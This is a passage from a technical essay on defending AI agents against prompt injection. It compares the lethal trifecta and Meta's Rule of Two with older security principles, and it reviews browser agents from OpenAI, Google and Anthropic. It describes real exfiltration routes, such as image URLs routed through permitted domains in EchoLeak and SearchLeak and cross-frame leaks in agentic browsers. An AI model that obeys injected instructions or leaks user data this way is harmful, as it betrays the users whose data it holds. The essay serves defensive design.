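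According to GitHub (2026), the server has also filtered its tools automatically by the token's permissions since January 2026. A user who limits the token's permissions therefore does not have to set the same limits again for the tools, but an agent with a broad token still gets a broad set of tools.

### How often vendors close the exit

Willison writes that vendors usually fixed the flaws on his list by "locking down the exfiltration vector". The list covers ChatGPT and its plugins, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q, Google NotebookLM, GitHub Copilot Chat, Google AI Studio, Microsoft Copilot, Slack, Mistral's Le Chat, xAI's Grok, Anthropic's iOS app, OpenAI's Operator, GitLab's Duo chatbot and the two cases above.

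The documented fixes mostly support him. Rehberger reports that Amazon stopped Q from displaying links, and that a ChatGPT plugin that could send email began asking for confirmation first. Willison recounts that GitLab restricted Duo's links and images to trusted domains. He also describes a later case at Salesforce, whose list of permitted image sources still included an expired domain. Researchers registered the domain and received customer data through it. Salesforce corrected the list and then prevented its agent from generating links to untrusted sites.

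Microsoft (2025) described this as deliberate policy that July, explaining that it designs its products so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on blocking every injection. It prefers deterministic measures where possible, such as blocking images and certain untrusted links. Its repair of EchoLeak may have gone beyond closing the route by which data left, however. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft also began removing links and embedded images from incoming external content.

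Some vendors did not block the route by which data could leave. xAI classified Rehberger's reports about Grok as informational. According to Willison, Google at first called a leak through images in Antigravity, its programming tool, intended behaviour, and later listed data theft there as a known issue it was working on. The makers of Cursor, another programming tool, responded to a similar report by advising users to connect only MCP servers with trusted content, which amounts to asking them to give up [A]. A chatbot can do without external images, but a programming agent uses the web and runs commands as part of its work, so its vendor has more than one route to block.

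Closing an exit can also take several attempts. OpenAI added a check on image addresses to ChatGPT in 2023, but Rehberger found that the mobile apps lacked it, as did the Mac app released the following year. The check ran in the program that displays the answer, so each new program needed its own.

Copilot leaked data again a year after EchoLeak. In the attack described in *SearchLeak* (June 2026), a report by the security company Varonis, the attacker sends the user a link to Copilot's real search page. The link contains instructions in place of search terms, and when the user clicks it, Copilot follows them as though the user had typed them. It searches the mailbox and puts the subject line of an email, which may contain a security code, into an image address. Microsoft's filter turned such images into harmless text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer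 as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, which was on the list of permitted domains, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address.

Microsoft has also patched SearchLeak. It called the flaw critical, although *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports numerical scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack needed a click, but the last step was almost the same. Both times, Microsoft's browser rule worked as written, and a Microsoft service on the permitted list passed the data on. Microsoft had written in 2025 that it looks for variants whenever it repairs a reported flaw, yet Bing was already on the list that Ravia printed that year. The list had 29 different entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain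 of a domain, and a single service that fetches outside addresses was enough to defeat it.

Even if every route for data to leave is blocked, [A] and [B] remain. An outsider's email can still reach Copilot's context window next to private files, and the model may still follow instructions in it. The attacker can then use the model's answer to deceive the user. Rehberger demonstrated this with the AI features in Google Docs, where hidden instructions in a document produced a message urging the user to call a scammer's phone number. He reported the problem to Google in June 2023, and it was still unresolved when he wrote about it in December 2024. This attack works without any data leaving, and neither rule covers misleading answers, so an attacker may still deceive the users of a product that satisfies both.

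### What the rules would have flagged

Neither rule existed when Microsoft and GitHub designed these products, so any judgment of them relies on hindsight. Copilot is the harder one to judge because it clearly had [A] and [B], but a designer who listed its tools would have found none that sends data out. Under Meta's rule, it could have passed as an [AB] agent. Willison's wording makes it easier to notice how data could leave, because he counts loading an image or offering a link as external communication.

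Microsoft's engineers did notice it, so they built the link filter and the list of domains. They could have argued in good faith that these removed [C]. Under the rules, a reviewer would have flagged Copilot only by refusing to count a filtered exit as closed. EchoLeak and SearchLeak are good reasons to refuse.

Copilot needed to stop displaying external images automatically. It would have lost little, since employees mainly want answers about their own documents. Checkmarx, a security company, quotes Google as explaining that Gemini doesn't display images from external addresses, so EchoLeak's route does not exist there. Copilot would also have had to stop showing links, at least those to outside sites, because a user might click one.

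Microsoft could instead have given up part of [A] by keeping email from outside the organization out of answers about internal matters. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail "by design", but in their table of defences, which they did not test, they mark a similar measure as failing against the final leak. Their first claim is more convincing, because the model can't follow instructions in an email it never receives. But employees also ask about projects that involve customers and suppliers, and Copilot would answer those questions worse without the outside email.

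GitHub's server is much easier to judge, because anyone who compared its list of tools with either rule would have found all three properties within minutes. Only Meta's rule permits all three under human approval. Anthropic's application asked for approval by default, so the combination complied with the Rule of Two until the user clicked "Always Allow". GitHub couldn't see that click, and Anthropic couldn't control how much access the user's token gave.

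Developers need an agent that can read issues, work on private code and propose changes, so a fix had to keep the server's tools but stop the agent from doing all of this across public and private repositories in one unsupervised session. Invariant Labs' limit of one repository per session does so, but makes the agent moderately less useful. For example, a developer whose public program depends on a private library could no longer ask the agent to trace a stranger's bug report from one into the other. The limit also covers only GitHub's tools, so an agent that works on a private repository and can browse the web can still leak private data through the web.

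## Older security rules: Chromium, least privilege and separation of duty

Meta borrowed the name and structure of its rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* applies to code that handles data from the internet, which includes almost all the code in a browser. Such code may have no more than two of three properties: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language, and high privilege. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019 and credits Alex Russell with pointing out its similarity to the trifecta. Two even older principles, least privilege and separation of duty, partly overlap with these rules.

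### How Chromium enforces its rule

The unsafe languages are mainly C and C++, in which a programming mistake can let a program corrupt its own memory. If a browser decodes pictures with C++ code, an attacker can take control of the decoder with a picture file built to trigger such a mistake. The Chromium project analysed 912 serious security bugs from 2015 onwards and attributed about 70% to memory mistakes.

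A process's privileges determine what an attacker gains by taking it over. Chrome's main process runs under the user's account, so it can do anything the user could do with their data and accounts. The process that displays a web page runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment with few rights. An input counts as untrustworthy if it has a complicated format or comes from an untrustworthy source.

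Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve a change or new feature that combines all three properties. The developer then has to drop one, and Chromium lists several ways to do so. One is to rewrite the code in a memory-safe language. Chromium replaced its C++ parser for JSON, a common data format, with one in Rust. Another is to move the code into a sandbox, as Chromium did with a tool that inspects ZIP files. The developer can also treat a complicated input as trustworthy, but only with cryptographic proof that it came from a company Chrome can trust, such as Google.

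Normalization changes the input instead. A sandboxed process decodes a complicated image file into a plain grid of pixels and passes the grid to the privileged process. Even if a malicious file takes over the sandboxed process, the privileged process still receives only pixels, which it can read with little risk.

Chromium exempts a few components from the rule, including a library for matching text patterns. The library is exempt because it accepts only a limited language and people have tested it against hostile input for years. These reasons could hardly justify exempting a language model, which accepts anything a person can write. Chromium also acknowledges that some of its code breaks the rule. On Windows, for example, the process that handles network traffic is C++ code that reads data from anyone and runs without a sandbox by default.

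The Chromium team concedes that the rule keeps developers from shipping some features, because starting a new process for untrusted data can take too many resources, especially on Android. The team concluded that sandboxing was reaching its limits and that it had to eliminate memory bugs at the source. With its expiry clause, Meta expresses a similar hope that researchers will one day repair the underlying weakness.

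### The model as the unsafe language

[A] corresponds to Chromium's untrustworthy inputs, while [B] and [C] are two kinds of privilege. Meta's list has no counterpart to the unsafe language, but in an agent the model itself is the unsafe part, because it can mistake a stranger's data for instructions. Chromium's developers can sometimes switch to Rust, but agent developers don't yet have a comparably safe model to switch to, so the unsafe property is always present.

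LeadDev's slide deck *What Your Browser Can Teach You…* (2024) explains that because a browser is written in C++, the unsafe language is "a given", so developers must separate untrustworthy inputs from high privilege. By the same logic, an agent with [A] could never have high privilege.

This is stricter than Meta's rule, and the two differ mainly on [AB] agents. Meta lets an agent read strangers' email alongside the user's private mail as long as it can't send anything out. In Chromium's terms, that agent is unsafe code that handles hostile input with access to a person's valuable data, so a reviewer should reject it, even though this is the only configuration in which Email-Bot could read a real inbox. An [AC] agent could pass if it ran in a tight sandbox, since the processes Chrome uses to display pages also handle whatever a website sends them. An agent with all three properties would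 fail even with human approval, because Chromium doesn't count asking the user as a way to drop a property.

Meta's more lenient rule is defensible because data theft requires both access to the data and a way to send it out, so removing either prevents it. Under [AB], the attacker can still deceive the user through the agent's answer, which Meta classes as a less serious outcome. That seems right for an agent that summarises newsletters but wrong for one that tells an accountant which bank account to pay, where the stricter rule makes more sense. EchoLeak also supports the stricter rule, because Copilot could have passed as an [AB] agent until researchers found a way to send data out.

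Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* puts models in the same category as unsafe languages because the software that runs them is written in memory-unsafe languages, not because of prompt injection. Another guideline, more relevant to agents, requires developers to assume that an attacker who can control any of a model's input controls all of its output. Tool calls are model output, so by this standard, once an agent has read a stranger's email, the program around it should treat every tool call as though the stranger had written it.

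The guidelines also forbid developers to use a model to sanitize data. Normalization works poorly for agents because a summary of a hostile email is still free text and can still contain instructions, whereas converting a picture to pixels, which have a trivial format, should destroy the attack. Chromium's alternative is to restrict a model's output to simple types, such as a list of numbers, much as *L3M* restricts its reader model to one of three words.

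*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes policies close to Chromium's logic. They restrict an agent's tool calls based on how sensitive the tool is and what triggered the call. If the trigger was untrusted text retrieved from a collection of documents, the agent may use only low-sensitivity tools. A separate policy for other outside information covers operations of moderate or high sensitivity that write or execute something. The agent can still use its more powerful tools for the user's own requests, so these policies limit it less than a permanent ban would. But the program has to work out which text triggered a call, which is difficult when the user's request and the untrusted text are in the same context window.

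### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with only the privileges the job needs. This limits the damage from an attack or a mistake.

Least privilege depends on the agent's task, whereas the Rule of Two depends only on how many of three properties the agent has. An agent can therefore satisfy one and break the other. A small museum that runs four agents can serve as an example.

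- The press agent summarizes newspaper articles that an ordinary program downloads for it. It can only display plain text to the staff.
- The loans agent answers emails from people who have lent objects to the museum. It looks up the loan in a private register and replies to the sender.
- The feedback agent sorts visitors' comments by theme and displays a plain-text report to the manager. Its account can read every file on the museum's server, including the personnel files.
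- The diary agent copies meeting times from the director's email into the director's calendar. It uses the director's own account, so it can also send mail, open any file and approve purchases.

| Agent | Properties | Least privilege | Rule of Two, without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | [A] | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Loans | [A], [B] and [C] | Satisfied | Broken |
| Feedback | [A] and [B] | Broken | Satisfied |
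| Diary | [A], [B] and [C] | Broken | Broken |

The loans agent needs all three properties to do its job. The museum has already limited it to one register and to replying only to whoever wrote in. An attacker can still write in, ask for another lender's home address and receive it. The agent has no unneeded access left for least privilege to remove, so the Rule of Two adds a protection by requiring a person to check the replies.

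The feedback agent complies with the Rule of Two because it can't send anything out. Even so, a visitor could write a comment telling it to include staff salaries in the report, and the manager might forward the report without reading it closely. Giving the agent an account with access only to the comments would prevent this, but the Rule of Two doesn't require that.

The diary agent breaks both least privilege and the Rule of Two, and the museum can fix only the first by trimming the agent's access. Suppose the museum gives it only the calendar and those messages that contain a meeting invitation. An attacker who could previously have stolen the director's files or bought things in the director's name can now do little more than add a false appointment or delete a real one. But the agent still reads strangers' text, sees private appointments and changes state, so it still has all three properties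 and may not run unsupervised.

Meta acknowledges that its rule only supplements least privilege. Applying least privilege first makes sense because it sometimes removes a property altogether. In the GitHub theft, a token limited to the public repository would have removed [B]. Developers can then use the Rule of Two to identify agents whose jobs are dangerous even with minimum access.

*AuthorityLens* (2026), which analyses who can make what happen in an agent system, distinguishes removing a route to an action from adding a participant the action requires. Least privilege removes routes, while separation of duty is the classic way to require another participant. In one of the paper's examples, a review by a Gemini model leaves every route in place but adds a necessary reviewer to the routes that reach the checker.

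### Separation of duty

A clerk who can both enter and approve a payment can invent a supplier and pocket the money. If one clerk enters payments and another approves them, the same fraud takes two people. Clark and Wilson made this separation of duty a main element of their 1987 policy for commercial computer systems. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) explains that the policy divides a process into steps and assigns each to a different person. Clark and Wilson also suggested choosing these people at random, so that two conspirators couldn't count on handling the same payment.

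Many organizations implement this through role-based access control. A role is a job function with certain permissions, and a person who starts a session activates some of the roles they hold. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines the model precisely (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology). ANSI made the model an American national standard with *Role Based Access Control* (2004).

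The NIST model has a static and a dynamic form of separation of duty. Both take a set of roles R and a number n. The static form bars anyone from holding n or more roles from R. The dynamic form lets a person hold them all, but not activate n or more in the same session. For example, an employee may hold the roles of both cashier and cashier supervisor, where the supervisor acknowledges corrections to a cashier's open drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first deactivate the cashier role, which means closing the drawer.

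If active(s) is the set of roles active in session s, the dynamic constraint is

|R ∩ active(s)| < n, where 2 ≤ n ≤ |R|.

If each of Meta's properties is treated as a role, with R = {A, B, C} and n = 3, the constraint becomes the Agents Rule of Two without its exception for supervision. A session may have any two of the properties but never all three. Ferraiolo and colleagues restricted users to human beings for simplicity but noted that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

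The lethal trifecta is closer to the static form, since Willison warns against ever giving one agent all three capabilities, even in separate sessions. Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid for real organizations, where people often have legitimate reasons to act in two conflicting roles. The argument for Meta's session limit is much the same, since an assistant may have good reason to browse the web in the morning and work on private files in the afternoon.

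In the same notation, Chromium's rule starts with three properties and n = 3. When the model counts as unsafe code, that property is always active, so only one of the other two is allowed. The constraint then reduces to R = {untrustworthy inputs, high privilege} and n = 2.

The NIST constraint counts only the roles that are active at a given moment. That works for a cashier, who stops being a cashier after closing the drawer. But an agent that has read untrusted or private text can't give up [A] or [B] that way, so for agents the constraint must keep counting them until the session ends.

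*Bounded Agents* (2026) applies such constraints to systems in which agents delegate work to each other. Its policy forbids certain pairs of actions in the same session and can also forbid longer sequences in a particular order. This is useful because the order of reading and sending matters, as it does with Email-Bot. Simon and Zurko describe a similar pattern in which two people may approve a purchase order in either sequence, but only after someone has created it.

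### Two clerks and two sessions

Separation of duty relies on people's behavior, which the formula doesn't express. The fraudulent clerk has to recruit the second clerk, who may refuse or report the attempt. Simon and Zurko stress that a conspiracy raises the risk of disclosure and capture. Ferraiolo and colleagues note that organizations can further reduce the chance of collusion by assigning the tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests.

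Two sessions of an agent usually run the same model, so both have the same weakness, and neither faces a penalty for taking part in an attack. The attacker doesn't have to target the second session separately, because injected text can pass to it from the first, for instance in a summary or a stored note.

Separation of duty also divides the legitimate job, as when one clerk enters a payment and another approves it, and the supplier still gets paid. Under the Rule of Two, the capabilities kept apart are those an attacker needs, but the job may need them too. The museum could split the loans agent into one session that reads the lender's email and another that consults the register and replies. The first session would then have to pass the lender's question to the second, with the same risk as in Email-Bot's fresh sessions.

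*Bounded Agents* avoids this problem by assuming that its attacker cannot operate across session boundaries. The ban on pairs of actions may hold within one session, but it does not protect against text that someone plants in one session for use in a later one. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) and *MemLineage* (2026) instead keep a label on stored text, so that its origin still counts when an agent reads it in a later session.

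Security researchers had already found a similar gap with human users. In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues consider a bank that forbids anyone to be both a teller and an auditor. A teller who is promoted to auditor during the year could check transactions they had handled themselves at the annual audit. Neither the static nor the dynamic constraint prevents this, because the person never held both roles at the same time.

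Chadwick and colleagues solve this by replacing the session with a "business context", such as an audit period or a single tax refund. They write the constraint as MMER({r₁, …, rₙ}, m, BC), which means no user may activate m or more of the n roles within the business context BC. For the bank, the roles are teller and auditor, m is 2, and the context is one audit period across all branches. The system has to keep a record of who did what until the context ends, even if the context spans many sessions.

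An agent's business context could be a single task, such as answering one lender's email. The constraint would then be MMER({A, B, C}, 3, this email). The museum could no longer get around the Rule of Two by having one session read the message and a fresh one reply using the register. But this version is sometimes too strict, because it counts properties across sessions without considering what passes between them. It would also forbid a design in which the first session passes on only "yes" or "no", even though an attacker could do very little with that.

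*L3M* controls the handover more strictly by separating the party that writes a program from the party that runs it. An approval between the two steps covers only the exact bytes of that program. In a version with several stages, the stage that fetches public software packages has access only to public files. Neither the agent that builds the program nor the agent that runs it has network access. The building agent can't run the program, and the running agent can't change it and can write only to a new folder.

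A hijacked builder could still produce a malicious program, and the runner would run it. The separation stops the program from changing after approval, but it doesn't make the program safe. The lack of a network prevents theft. *L3M* enforces some separations on every agent, such as a ban on granting itself permissions, but lets developers decide whether to use the staged build.

### Human approval as a second key

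Saltzer and Schroeder's list also contains separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Simon and Zurko recount that Saltzer and Schroeder credited Needham with making this observation in 1973. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock.

Meta's exception for supervised agents follows this principle. The agent drafts an email and a person decides whether to send it, so an attacker who has deceived the model still needs the person's approval. Dividing a task between an agent and a person is closer to the older rule of dividing it between two clerks than using two agent sessions is. A person can also be fooled, but usually not by the same sentence that hijacks a model.

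The two keys must be independent, and an application can easily undermine this. Suppose the loans agent asks a museum employee to approve a reply and describes it as "confirms the return date". If the model wrote that description after reading the attacker's email, the attacker may turn both keys with one deception. The program should display the actual recipient and the full text, then send exactly what the employee approved. *L3M*'s approval of exact bytes meets the requirement to send only what was approved. A user who clicks "Always Allow" has given both keys to the agent. Displaying the full text doesn't ensure that people read it.

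An approval step also protects only the routes that pass through it. *AuthorityLens* makes this point about controls in general. Requiring approval for outgoing mail would not have stopped the data thefts through images.

If a second model takes over the approval, as Meta hopes, its independence from the first will matter too. A copy of the same model that reads the same hostile email would be a poor independent check. A reviewer that sees only the user's request and the proposed action would be more independent, although the attacker's text could still reach it inside the proposed email. Ordinary software that checks the recipient against a fixed list doesn't have this weakness, but it can't judge whether the contents are appropriate.

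Chrome's guidelines for language models also recommend giving people an opportunity to check any text that a model writes on their behalf before it goes to a third party. The stated reason is that models can write convincing text that is wrong, even when nobody is steering them. The guidelines recommend this review in addition to sandboxing, whereas Meta accepts human approval in place of removing a property.

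### The Chinese Wall

Under the Rule of Two, what an agent may do next depends partly on what it has already read. Financial firms have long had similar rules. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models one mathematically. An analyst who has seen a company's confidential plans must not advise its competitors. The firm therefore groups the files of competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes, and an analyst may see only one company's files in each class.

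Suppose the firm has files on one bank and two oil companies, A and B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open the bank's files but never Oil Company B's. If the analyst opens Oil Company B's files first, Oil Company A's are off limits instead. Fixed clearances, like those in military systems, can't express both the free first choice and the ban that follows it, so the computer has to record which files each analyst has opened.

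An agent's program needs a simpler record, with two yes-or-no entries for each session: whether the agent has read untrusted text, and whether it has read private data or gained access to a sensitive system. The program permits actions under [C] until both entries are yes. Email-Bot's switch from [BC] to [AB] fits this record, because the entry for untrusted text becomes yes only when the bot opens strangers' mail.

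This is more permissive than a literal reading of Meta's definitions, which describe what an agent "can" process or access. By that wording, Email-Bot has [A] from the start because it has a tool for reading strangers' mail. But Meta allows an agent to change configuration within a session, so a program that enables and disables tools in a safe order could comply. Meta left out the details of such transitions for brevity.

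Brewer and Nash also considered leaks through a third company's files. Suppose one analyst can read the files of Oil Company A and the bank, while another can read those of Oil Company B and the bank. If the first analyst copies a fact about Oil Company A into the bank's files, the second can read it there, although neither has opened a forbidden file. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash bar analysts from writing to one company's files while they can read another company's confidential information.

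Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that under this rule a person can lose write access they previously had. They add that the original paper didn't fully specify how write access works, so readers have interpreted it in several ways. Meta's one-way switch revokes access much as this rule does.

The bank's files in this example work like an agent's memory. When one session writes to the memory and another reads from it, information can cross a boundary even though neither session violates it. The Chinese Wall policy therefore also supports counting an agent's lasting notes to itself as a change of state.

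Brewer and Nash let information flow freely once the firm has sanitized it by disguising which company it concerns. They assume that sanitizing is possible and report that it has worked in practice. A museum could remove names and addresses from its register before an agent sees it, which would leave less private data under [B]. But no known way of rewriting a stranger's email, which falls under [A], reliably removes every instruction while keeping the full meaning.

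The policy also poses a problem for Meta's fresh sessions. Brewer and Nash insist that the record of past access must belong to the human user. If each combination of user and program had its own record, an analyst could read both oil companies' files by opening them in different programs. Starting a new agent session to escape the old one's history seems to get around the policy in the same way.

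Unlike an analyst, who still remembers the first program after opening a second, an agent session with an empty context window retains nothing from earlier sessions. Meta's reset is therefore legitimate if nothing else carries over. If the agent keeps files, summaries or a memory, the record must also be kept, but it needn't apply to everything the agent does. Simon and Zurko cite Sandhu's warning that systems restrict information flow more than necessary if they don't distinguish a user from the processes that act for that user. For an agent, this suggests attaching the record to the stored text, so that a new session is restricted only if it opens something that an earlier session left behind.

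## Browser agents, with and without the user's logins

Meta's example of an [AC] agent is a web research assistant that can open any address on the web, fill out forms and change its plan based on what it finds. It reads pages written by strangers [A] and sends requests to arbitrary servers [C], so its designers have to prevent it from accessing sensitive systems or private data [B]. They run its browser in a restrictive sandbox "without preloaded session data", limit its access to private information beyond the user's prompt, and tell the user how it might share their data.

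Session data is mainly login cookies. When someone signs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a short piece of secret text, and the browser sends it back with every later request. The site treats whoever sends the cookie as the user. An agent working in the user's everyday browser is therefore already signed in to their mail, their bank and perhaps their employer's systems. The research assistant starts with an empty browser, so it isn't signed in to any site.

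### What the research assistant can and cannot do

Suppose a user has had a knee operation and wants a physiotherapist near their flat with appointments on Thursdays. The research assistant can find clinics, compare prices, read reviews and send questions through public contact forms. It can't read the surgeon's letter in the user's mailbox, book through a patient portal, pay a deposit or add the appointment to a calendar. If a clinic takes bookings through a public form, the assistant could fill it in, but only if the user had typed their name and phone number into the prompt.

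But the prompt is also private. In this example it reveals an operation, a neighbourhood and a free day. A planted review that hijacks the assistant can make it send these details to the attacker's server as part of a web address. The [AC] design doesn't stop this, which is presumably why Meta wants the user informed. The risk seems acceptable for a search like this one. It is less acceptable when a lawyer pastes a client's contract into the prompt, because the agent then holds sensitive data even without logins, and the developer can't control what people type.

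The sandbox also has to keep the agent away from anything it could reach without a password. On an office network, that might include internal pages that open for any computer in the building.

### The same agent with logins

With the user's logins, the agent could read the surgeon's letter, book the appointment and add it to the calendar, but it would also have all three properties. Two days before Anthropic announced an agentic browser extension in August, Willison (2025) wrote that he strongly expected the whole concept of such an extension to be "fatally flawed".

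Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading another site's pages, so a malicious page in one tab can't read a bank's page in the next. An agent that can read both tabs may undo this separation by carrying text between them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in January and February 2026. In their attack, the user visits a malicious page that contains a frame from another site, such as a bank, and asks the agent for a summary. Instructions on the page tell the agent to include the frame's contents and type the summary into a form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

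The attack worked on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so a successful injection could have done the same there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used dummy pages, and the attack needs a sensitive site that lets other sites embed it in a frame. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. They still showed that in several of these products the separation between websites is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less and had stronger security.

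### Why [A] is hard to give up

A browser agent could keep the user's logins and comply with the Rule of Two as [BC] if it read only trustworthy pages, but trustworthy sites often carry text from untrustworthy people. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists malicious sites, embedded third-party content and user reviews as sources of injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that their attack also works in reverse, with a malicious advertisement stealing from the legitimate page around it.

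Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* advises people to avoid unfamiliar websites and those with content from unknown users. Taken literally, this rules out most online shops, any newspaper with a comment section, and webmail. A company can follow the advice more closely by giving the agent a list of approved sites, as Anthropic recommends for organizations with sensitive data. But a supplier's portal on that list may display text the supplier wrote, and a support system displays whatever customers send in. To follow the advice fully, the company would have to limit the list to tools in which only employees can write, and the agent would then have little use for a browser.

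Makers of browser agents have therefore mostly kept [A] and worked on [B] and [C].

### OpenAI: from logged-out browsing to saved sign-ins

OpenAI's Atlas browser had an optional logged-out mode for its agent that removed [B], access to sensitive systems or private data. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent in this mode used no existing cookies and did not log in to any account without specific approval. Users lost its help with anything behind a login, much as they would with Meta's research assistant. *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (Hale, 2026) reported the browser's closure in July after ten months.

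That same month OpenAI introduced a cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers and is separate from the browser on the user's device. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, at launch it worked only on public pages and stopped whenever a site asked for a sign-in or a payment, without users having to choose these limits. Yet the agent could still have [B], because ChatGPT could combine the public web with connected apps. One of OpenAI's examples was tracking a package with details from the user's email account, and an agent that reads mail this way can leak it even when logged out of every website.

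The restriction on sign-ins was gone by November 2026. The updated version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* invited users to sign in and said the session would persist for later tasks until it expired. The user enters the password in a secure form that the model can't see. This protects the password, but the agent still has access to the signed-in account and could misuse it if hijacked.

OpenAI now relies on approvals. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new website. Users can instead let ChatGPT review addresses itself or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. ChatGPT also asks for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or create a commitment, such as a booking. The website check would catch a hijacked agent trying to send data to an unfamiliar server. It wouldn't help if the agent sent the data to the site that contained the malicious text, because the user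 had to approve that site before the agent could read it.

OpenAI offers an extension that lets an agent work in the user's own Chrome, with its tabs and logins. The extension asks before using each website, and OpenAI labels the option to stop asking "Elevated Risk".

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's optional limit on outgoing requests, restricts [C] and leaves [A] and [B] in place. OpenAI announced it in February 2026 and, according to Willison (2026), was extending it to personal accounts by June. When the setting is on, ChatGPT browses stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI promises in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* that no live request leaves its network. A hijacked model could still try to open an address containing stolen text, but the request would never reach the attacker's server.

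Users lose a good deal when they turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists live browsing, images from the web, deep research, the older agent mode and file downloads among the features that the setting disables or limits. It doesn't mention the cloud browser, but a ban on live browsing should rule that out too. The user with the bad knee could still upload the surgeon's letter and ask about it alongside stored copies of clinics' pages, but ChatGPT couldn't check whether Thursday was free or send an enquiry. Meta's research assistant has almost exactly the opposite limits, since it could check the date and send the enquiry but couldn't use the letter.

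The protection has gaps, some of them deliberate. A user can switch it off for a single chat, and it doesn't restrict the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In managed workspaces, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app that writes to a place an attacker can read restores [C]. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode will prevent data theft and considers it unnecessary for most users.

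### Chrome's two lists of sites

Google launched auto browse, an agent inside Chrome, on 28 January 2026 (9to5Google, *Chrome rolling out Gemini 3-powered ‘auto browse’ with Google AI Pro*, 2026). Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* confirms that the agent can use every site the user is signed in to. Google removes none of the three properties, but by default it narrows [B] and [C] for each task.

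In the design Parker describes, Chrome keeps two lists of origins, which are roughly websites, for each session. The agent may read pages from the first list, and may read, click and type on pages from the second. A gating function, which receives no untrusted web content, selects the sites the task needs. Content from any other site doesn't reach the model, even when it sits in a frame on a page the agent is reading.

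In one of Parker's examples, an agent collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Under the full design, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site writable. If a comment under the recipe hijacked the agent, the attacker could still tamper with the shopping, but the agent couldn't open the user's bank, which is on neither list. The agent could see the delivery address in the grocery account, but it couldn't type that address into the recipe site. To keep the agent from leaking the address through a link, Chrome limits any URL the model composes to known, public ones.

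The first version separated sites less, because it tracked only the writable list. Without a read-only list, the recipe site has to be either writable as well or untracked, and both are worse than read-only. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the preconditions for their attack in Chrome a few weeks later. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, but did not mention two separate lists.

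Even the complete design can't separate the parts of a single site. In webmail, as in Email-Bot's inbox, spam and private messages are in the same place. They share an origin with the button for sending mail, and the agent needs permission to read and write there.

Google covers such cases with further checks. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It sees a description of the action but no page content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also asks the user to approve the plan at the start, and it checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, before opening them. Google "aims to ask" before the agent sends messages, submits forms or changes data, and has the user complete payments personally. With these limits, the agent is somewhat slower and can't see unrelated content.

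Gemini Spark, Google's assistant for longer tasks, can also use a remote browser without the user's logins. A task in that browser stops at a sign-in page until the user takes over. As with OpenAI's first cloud browser, the lack of logins doesn't remove [B], because Spark also draws on connected apps and earlier chats.

### Permissions in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's extension formerly called Claude for Chrome, works in the user's own browser with their existing logins. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published by late August 2026, recommends it for internal dashboards, old systems and vendor portals that have no other connection to Claude. Anthropic's safety page strongly advises against using it on work accounts with sensitive company data, which would rule out most internal dashboards because they show such data.

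Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes:

- In Manual, Claude asks before acting, or presents a plan with a list of websites. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works alone within it, but still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.
- In Auto, a classifier checks each action for danger and against the user's request. Claude stops to ask only when needed.
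- In Skip, Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions automatically.

None of these modes removes a property, and all three let the agent use the user's accounts. Manual narrows [C] by relying on the user's attention, and Auto does so by relying on a model's judgement. Anthropic made Auto the default in the side panel that runs its Cowork agent, so users there have to choose Manual to review each step, and doing so takes up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

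Anthropic also prohibits some actions in every mode, including purchases, permanent deletions and "completing instructions from emails or web content". A program can block a purchase if it recognizes the payment page. The ban on instructions from web content relies on the model to obey it, and a model that could do so reliably would be immune to prompt injection and wouldn't need either design rule.

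Users can narrow [B] by running the extension in a separate browser profile without sensitive accounts, as Anthropic recommends. In a profile with no accounts at all, Claude would be much like Meta's research assistant.

### The forged click

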